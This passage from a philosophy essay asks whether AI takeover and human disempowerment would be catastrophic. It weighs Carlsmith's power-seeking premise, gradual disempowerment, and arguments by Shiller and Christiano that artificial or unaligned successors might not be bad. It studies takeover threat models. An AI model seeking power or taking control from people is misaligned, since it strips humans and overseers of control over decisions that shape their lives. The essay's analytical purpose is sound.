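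Thorstad also lists reasons someone might reject the sixth premise: creating happy people may not make the world better, our descendants might suffer, or our posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. He presents these as reasons to think a future without humanity would not be catastrophic, but Carlsmith's premise is about disempowerment, which people could survive. Someone with a person-affecting view can be indifferent to whether future generations exist and still think it terrible for machines to take control from 8 billion living people.

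### Attempts to leave out the value judgment

Researchers have tried several ways to study loss of control without settling these questions. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which combinations of failures lead to an accident. At the top of the tree, a catastrophe happens if a superintelligent AI system gains a decisive advantage over humanity and then acts unsafely. Barrett and Baum say they are "intentionally mute" about what counts as a major global catastrophe, which they call a thorny moral issue.

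This lets people with different values use the same diagram to look for places to intervene, such as review boards for risky research or software that confines an AI system. But nobody can calculate the probability at the top of the diagram without deciding what counts as a catastrophe, and the meaning of "unsafely" depends on the same decision.

Barrett and Baum also make one exception to their silence by assuming, without endorsing the view, that it is not inherently catastrophic for humanity to lose control of its own destiny. The shape of the tree depends on this assumption. If losing control were a catastrophe in itself, the system's decisive advantage would be enough for a catastrophe, whether or not the system then acted unsafely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system gains a decisive advantage and, if it does, a 30% chance that it kills everyone. With the same factual estimates,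 the probability of catastrophe is 3% on their assumption and 10% if losing control is itself a catastrophe.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is undesirable and asks what would bring it about. He shows that humans need not lose power just because AI systems gain it. The argument that they must assumes that whenever someone gains power someone else loses it, which confuses power *to* do things with power *over* other people. A scientist who cures cancer and becomes rich gains power to do things, and so do the patients. Power over others requires someone to be subject to it, but even this need not disempower anyone. A basketball coach has power over the players, but if the coach uses it with their consent and for their good, it would be strange to call the players disempowered.

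Bales therefore distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment, which apply to outcome C in different ways:

| Form | What it means | Does it happen in C? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Machines have illegitimate power over humans | Only if the machines' power is illegitimate |
| Incapacitation | Humans lose the ability to build flourishing lives | Not if a comfortable life without collective control can be a flourishing one |
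| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation | Yes |

"Illegitimate" and "flourishing" are evaluative, and Bales acknowledges that he sometimes uses thick concepts such as domination because avoiding them would be "needlessly constraining". They require hard judgments. On one view he discusses, power over people is domination unless the holder uses it for those people's benefit, so machines that ran the world for our sake would not dominate us. Another view holds that power can be domination even if nobody ever uses it, so machines that always left the people in C alone could still dominate them.

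Disenfranchisement is the only form that comes close to being purely descriptive, and it is also the one whose badness people dispute most. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from people losing democratic control, yet both could count as disenfranchisement if machines took over. The term lets him describe clearly what could happen, but he would need evaluative terms to explain why it matters.

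A simpler approach is to discuss only extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use "existential risk" primarily to mean the risk of human extinction, because they think current discussions of AI are mostly about that risk. This makes the event easy to identify, but it leaves out C.

Defining existential risk as the risk of extinction also changes Carlsmith's argument. Swoboda and colleagues write that Carlsmith offers no definition of existential risk and focuses on disempowerment that ultimately leads to extinction, but his 2021 report gives a definition, and none of its premises requires extinction. Under the extinction definition, the sixth premise would become "this disempowerment will lead to human extinction". That is a factual claim, and Carlsmith's 95% was not an estimate of it. If half of all disempowerments ended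 in extinction, the argument's total probability would be 2.7%. Someone using the original premise would get the same figure if they were certain that people would survive but only 50% confident that their loss of control would be a catastrophe. A writer would still need an evaluative premise to conclude that extinction would be terrible.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, avoid leaving out C by defining several outcomes. Extinction means that no humans remain. In irreversible collapse, humans may survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way to regain it, even if people remain healthy and rich. Giving each outcome a separate probability, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp recommended, would let readers with different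 values use the same forecast.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that the outcomes can overlap, so an analyst can't always add their probabilities. A war between machines and humans might destroy civilisation and leave the survivors powerless. Counting this once as collapse and again as disempowerment would exaggerate the risk.

But Sienicki and Sienicki call all three outcomes existential and, much like Bostrom, define existential AI risk as a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Irene can accept that C is disempowerment and still deny that it curtails humanity's potential drastically enough to count. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that classifying disempowerment as existential involves "normative judgments about which forms of influence matter". In their scheme, even extinction counts as existential only if no successors would carry on whatever made humanity's future valuable,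 which they assume. They say that an assessment that allowed for such successors would have to revise the classification.

### Comfort and self-government

One reason to fear disempowerment is that powerless people may end up poor or dead. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power. They say that economies and states now serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions need people. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and workers then spend their wages on things they want. If machines did the work more cheaply, money would no longer go mainly to workers. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens, and a company that kept human managers would lose business to competitors that didn't.

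In the worst version, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is very rich. The only bridging premise needed to call this a catastrophe is that it is bad for people to starve, which hardly anyone would dispute.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous because they own shares or receive government payments, but machines make more and more of the decisions. Eventually almost all economic activity might serve purposes that have nothing to do with humans. They think this would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell below its current level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. This view is very similar to C, and it needs a much more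 controversial premise than the claim that starvation is bad.

These two reasons are easy to confuse. People who say they would hate to live in C may doubt that the comfort would last, since powerless people have no way to protect it if the machines' behaviour changes. That fear is sensible, but it is about welfare, and the description of C rules it out by stipulating that people keep ample food, housing and medicine. To find out whether Paul values self-government for its own sake, we have to ask how bad he would consider C if he were certain the comfort would continue.

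Paul might reply with a case about one person. Suppose a kind and extremely competent guardian made every important decision for a woman, including where she lived and what work she did, and she was as comfortable as she would have been otherwise. Many people would think she had lost something important, even if she didn't mind. He could say that the same thing happens to humanity in C.

The comparison is imperfect because people in C might still choose their own homes, friends and work, and lose only their share in collective decisions. For most people that share is already tiny, since one vote among millions almost never changes the result. Paul could answer that people value belonging to a group that governs itself, as citizens of a small country can value its independence without personally influencing its policies. But this value depends on who was in control before. If a dictator already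 ruled the world, a machine takeover would take power from him and leave everyone else roughly where they were. So even someone who cares deeply about self-government should not count every loss of human control as equally bad.

### AI systems as successors

Some philosophers deny that a good future needs humans. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humanity should eventually replace itself with artificial beings. He assumes that people will be able to create minds that fall in love, feel joy and write novels but lack human defects such as ageing and cruelty. Because land, energy and materials are limited, he argues, those that sustain human lives could instead sustain better artificial ones.

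The argument relies on the principle that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires a comparatively small sacrifice from them, even if it changes who will exist. Shiller defends this by comparing it with a duty not to make the future worse, which he expects more people to accept. Under this duty, it would be wrong to keep warming the climate for a small economic gain, even though the future people who suffer would owe their existence to that choice. He thinks it is hard to justify this duty without accepting a similar one to make the future better.

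An obvious objection is that humanity itself is worth conserving, a view Mogensen attributes to Cohen and Frick. Shiller calls people's attachment to their species understandable but doesn't think it has a strong justification. Someone with a person-affecting view can also reject Shiller's principle, but then has to explain in some other way why ruining the climate is wrong.

Shiller offers little reassurance to anyone who expects the events in Carlsmith's premises. He explicitly rules out forcing replacement on existing people. In his scenario, humans would die out gradually as each generation chose to have artificial children or fewer human ones, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. People would also design these descendants to have good lives. In Carlsmith's scenario, by contrast, machines take power against people's wishes and pursue objectives that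 nobody meant to give them. Someone could therefore accept Shiller's whole argument and still assign Carlsmith's sixth premise a probability of 95%.

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has considered successors that nobody designed to do what humans want. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his remark that many people feel "we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do". In one example, which he calls implausible, researchers run a simulation of Earth until it evolves a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and hand over control. Christiano calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. The simulated people would be unaligned in this sense because they would follow their own plans, but they might be as kind as we are. Christiano suggests testing this before the handover by checking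 whether they would hand control to a simulated civilisation of their own rather than risk extinction.

On this definition, "unaligned" is a descriptive word, so calling a successor unaligned doesn't imply that it would be bad. Greaves's unfeeling machines, which create many beings with good lives, might be another example of an unaligned successor that isn't bad.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people dismiss futures with unaligned AIs because they picture a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Its main evidence is a poll its author ran on Twitter, which is weak support for a claim about why people believe something. A belief that comes from a stereotype can also still be true. The important question is how likely real systems are to have goals as empty as making paperclips, and two people who agree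 completely about what makes a future good can disagree about that.

### When there is no moment of takeover

Carlsmith's 5.4% covers only disempowerment by AI systems that seek power in unintended ways. The gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without such systems, so its probability would have to be added to his. The process also fits some definitions of catastrophe less well.

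*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Ord as using "catastrophe" in its usual sense of "a single decisive event", not for a combination of events that is bad in total. Kasirzadeh contrasts such decisive risks with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse permanently. Her accumulative path still ends with a collapse that people would notice, whereas in relative disempowerment the economy might be growing quickly the whole time.

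This is also a problem for Greaves's formula. Suppose the expected value of the future is 100, and extinction is worth 0. Over a century, people hand a hundred kinds of decision to machines, and each handover unexpectedly removes 3% of the remaining value. By the end, the expected value has fallen to about 4.8, a loss of more than 95%. But no single handover comes near the lower threshold of 50%, so none of them is an existential catastrophe. An analyst can solve this by treating all hundred handovers as one event, which passes both the 50% and 90% thresholds. The formula includes no rule for whether to group them, so whether a catastrophe has happened depends on the analyst's choice.

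Gradual disempowerment also makes it harder to say that machines forced anything on us, because every step could be voluntary. A patient prefers the more accurate diagnosis, a company buys the better forecast, and voters elect the party whose software runs the railways better. Carlsmith wants humanity to share power only if it does so on purpose and with full knowledge, and this process would fail that test if nobody had chosen the overall result. But many large changes happen through separate choices like these. Nobody decided that most of humanity should live in cities, and few people think that this alone makes urbanisation a catastrophe. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be worse if people couldn't reverse it, or if they would have refused had they seen where it was leading. Both conditions are partly factual, so evidence could help settle whether they hold.

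*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios on the grounds that both assume technological progress in AI will continue without interruption. That objection concerns whether gradual disempowerment will happen, not whether it would be bad.

### Defining AI safety by harm

The bridging premise also affects what counts as research on AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project should belong to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They think researchers too often reserve the name for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause, or for work that uses the methods of safety engineering. Their definition also includes research on biased algorithms, misinformation and invasions of privacy.

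Because "harm" is partly evaluative, we can't tell from the definition alone whether a project to prevent C belongs to AI safety. If C must actually be harmful, Irene and Paul can disagree about whether the project belongs. If the researchers only need to consider C harmful, Paul's project belongs because he believes it is, and Irene can accept this without sharing his belief.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that AI safety research generally assumes the outcomes it tries to prevent are harmful, and that work challenging this assumption often falls outside the field. This division of labour is usually reasonable, since heart surgeons, for example, don't need to prove that heart attacks are bad. It works less well for C, because a paper arguing that C is not worth preventing often wouldn't count as AI safety research, even though a paper on how to prevent C would.

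Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that questions about power and legitimacy "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". Someone who thinks C would be bad only because the machines had no right to rule might therefore find the field's vocabulary unhelpful. But they count the private concentration of power as an AI safety topic, so they may be using "harm" broadly enough to cover some losses of control that leave everyone comfortable. The more broadly the word is used, however, the less anyone can infer about people's welfare from calling something harmful.

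An alternative is to define the field by events. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which describes the problem of AI safety as the possibility that advanced AI threatens the survival of the human species or leads to its permanent disempowerment. This definition names what might happen without calling it harmful, so Irene and Paul could agree about which projects it covers. But it would exclude most work on bias and privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider this a serious drawback, because they think a field's boundaries influence which research gets priority and which experts politicians listen to. Their concern also applies to the bridging premise. If politicians consult only people whose field assumes that losing control would be harmful, they may never hear anyone defend that assumption.
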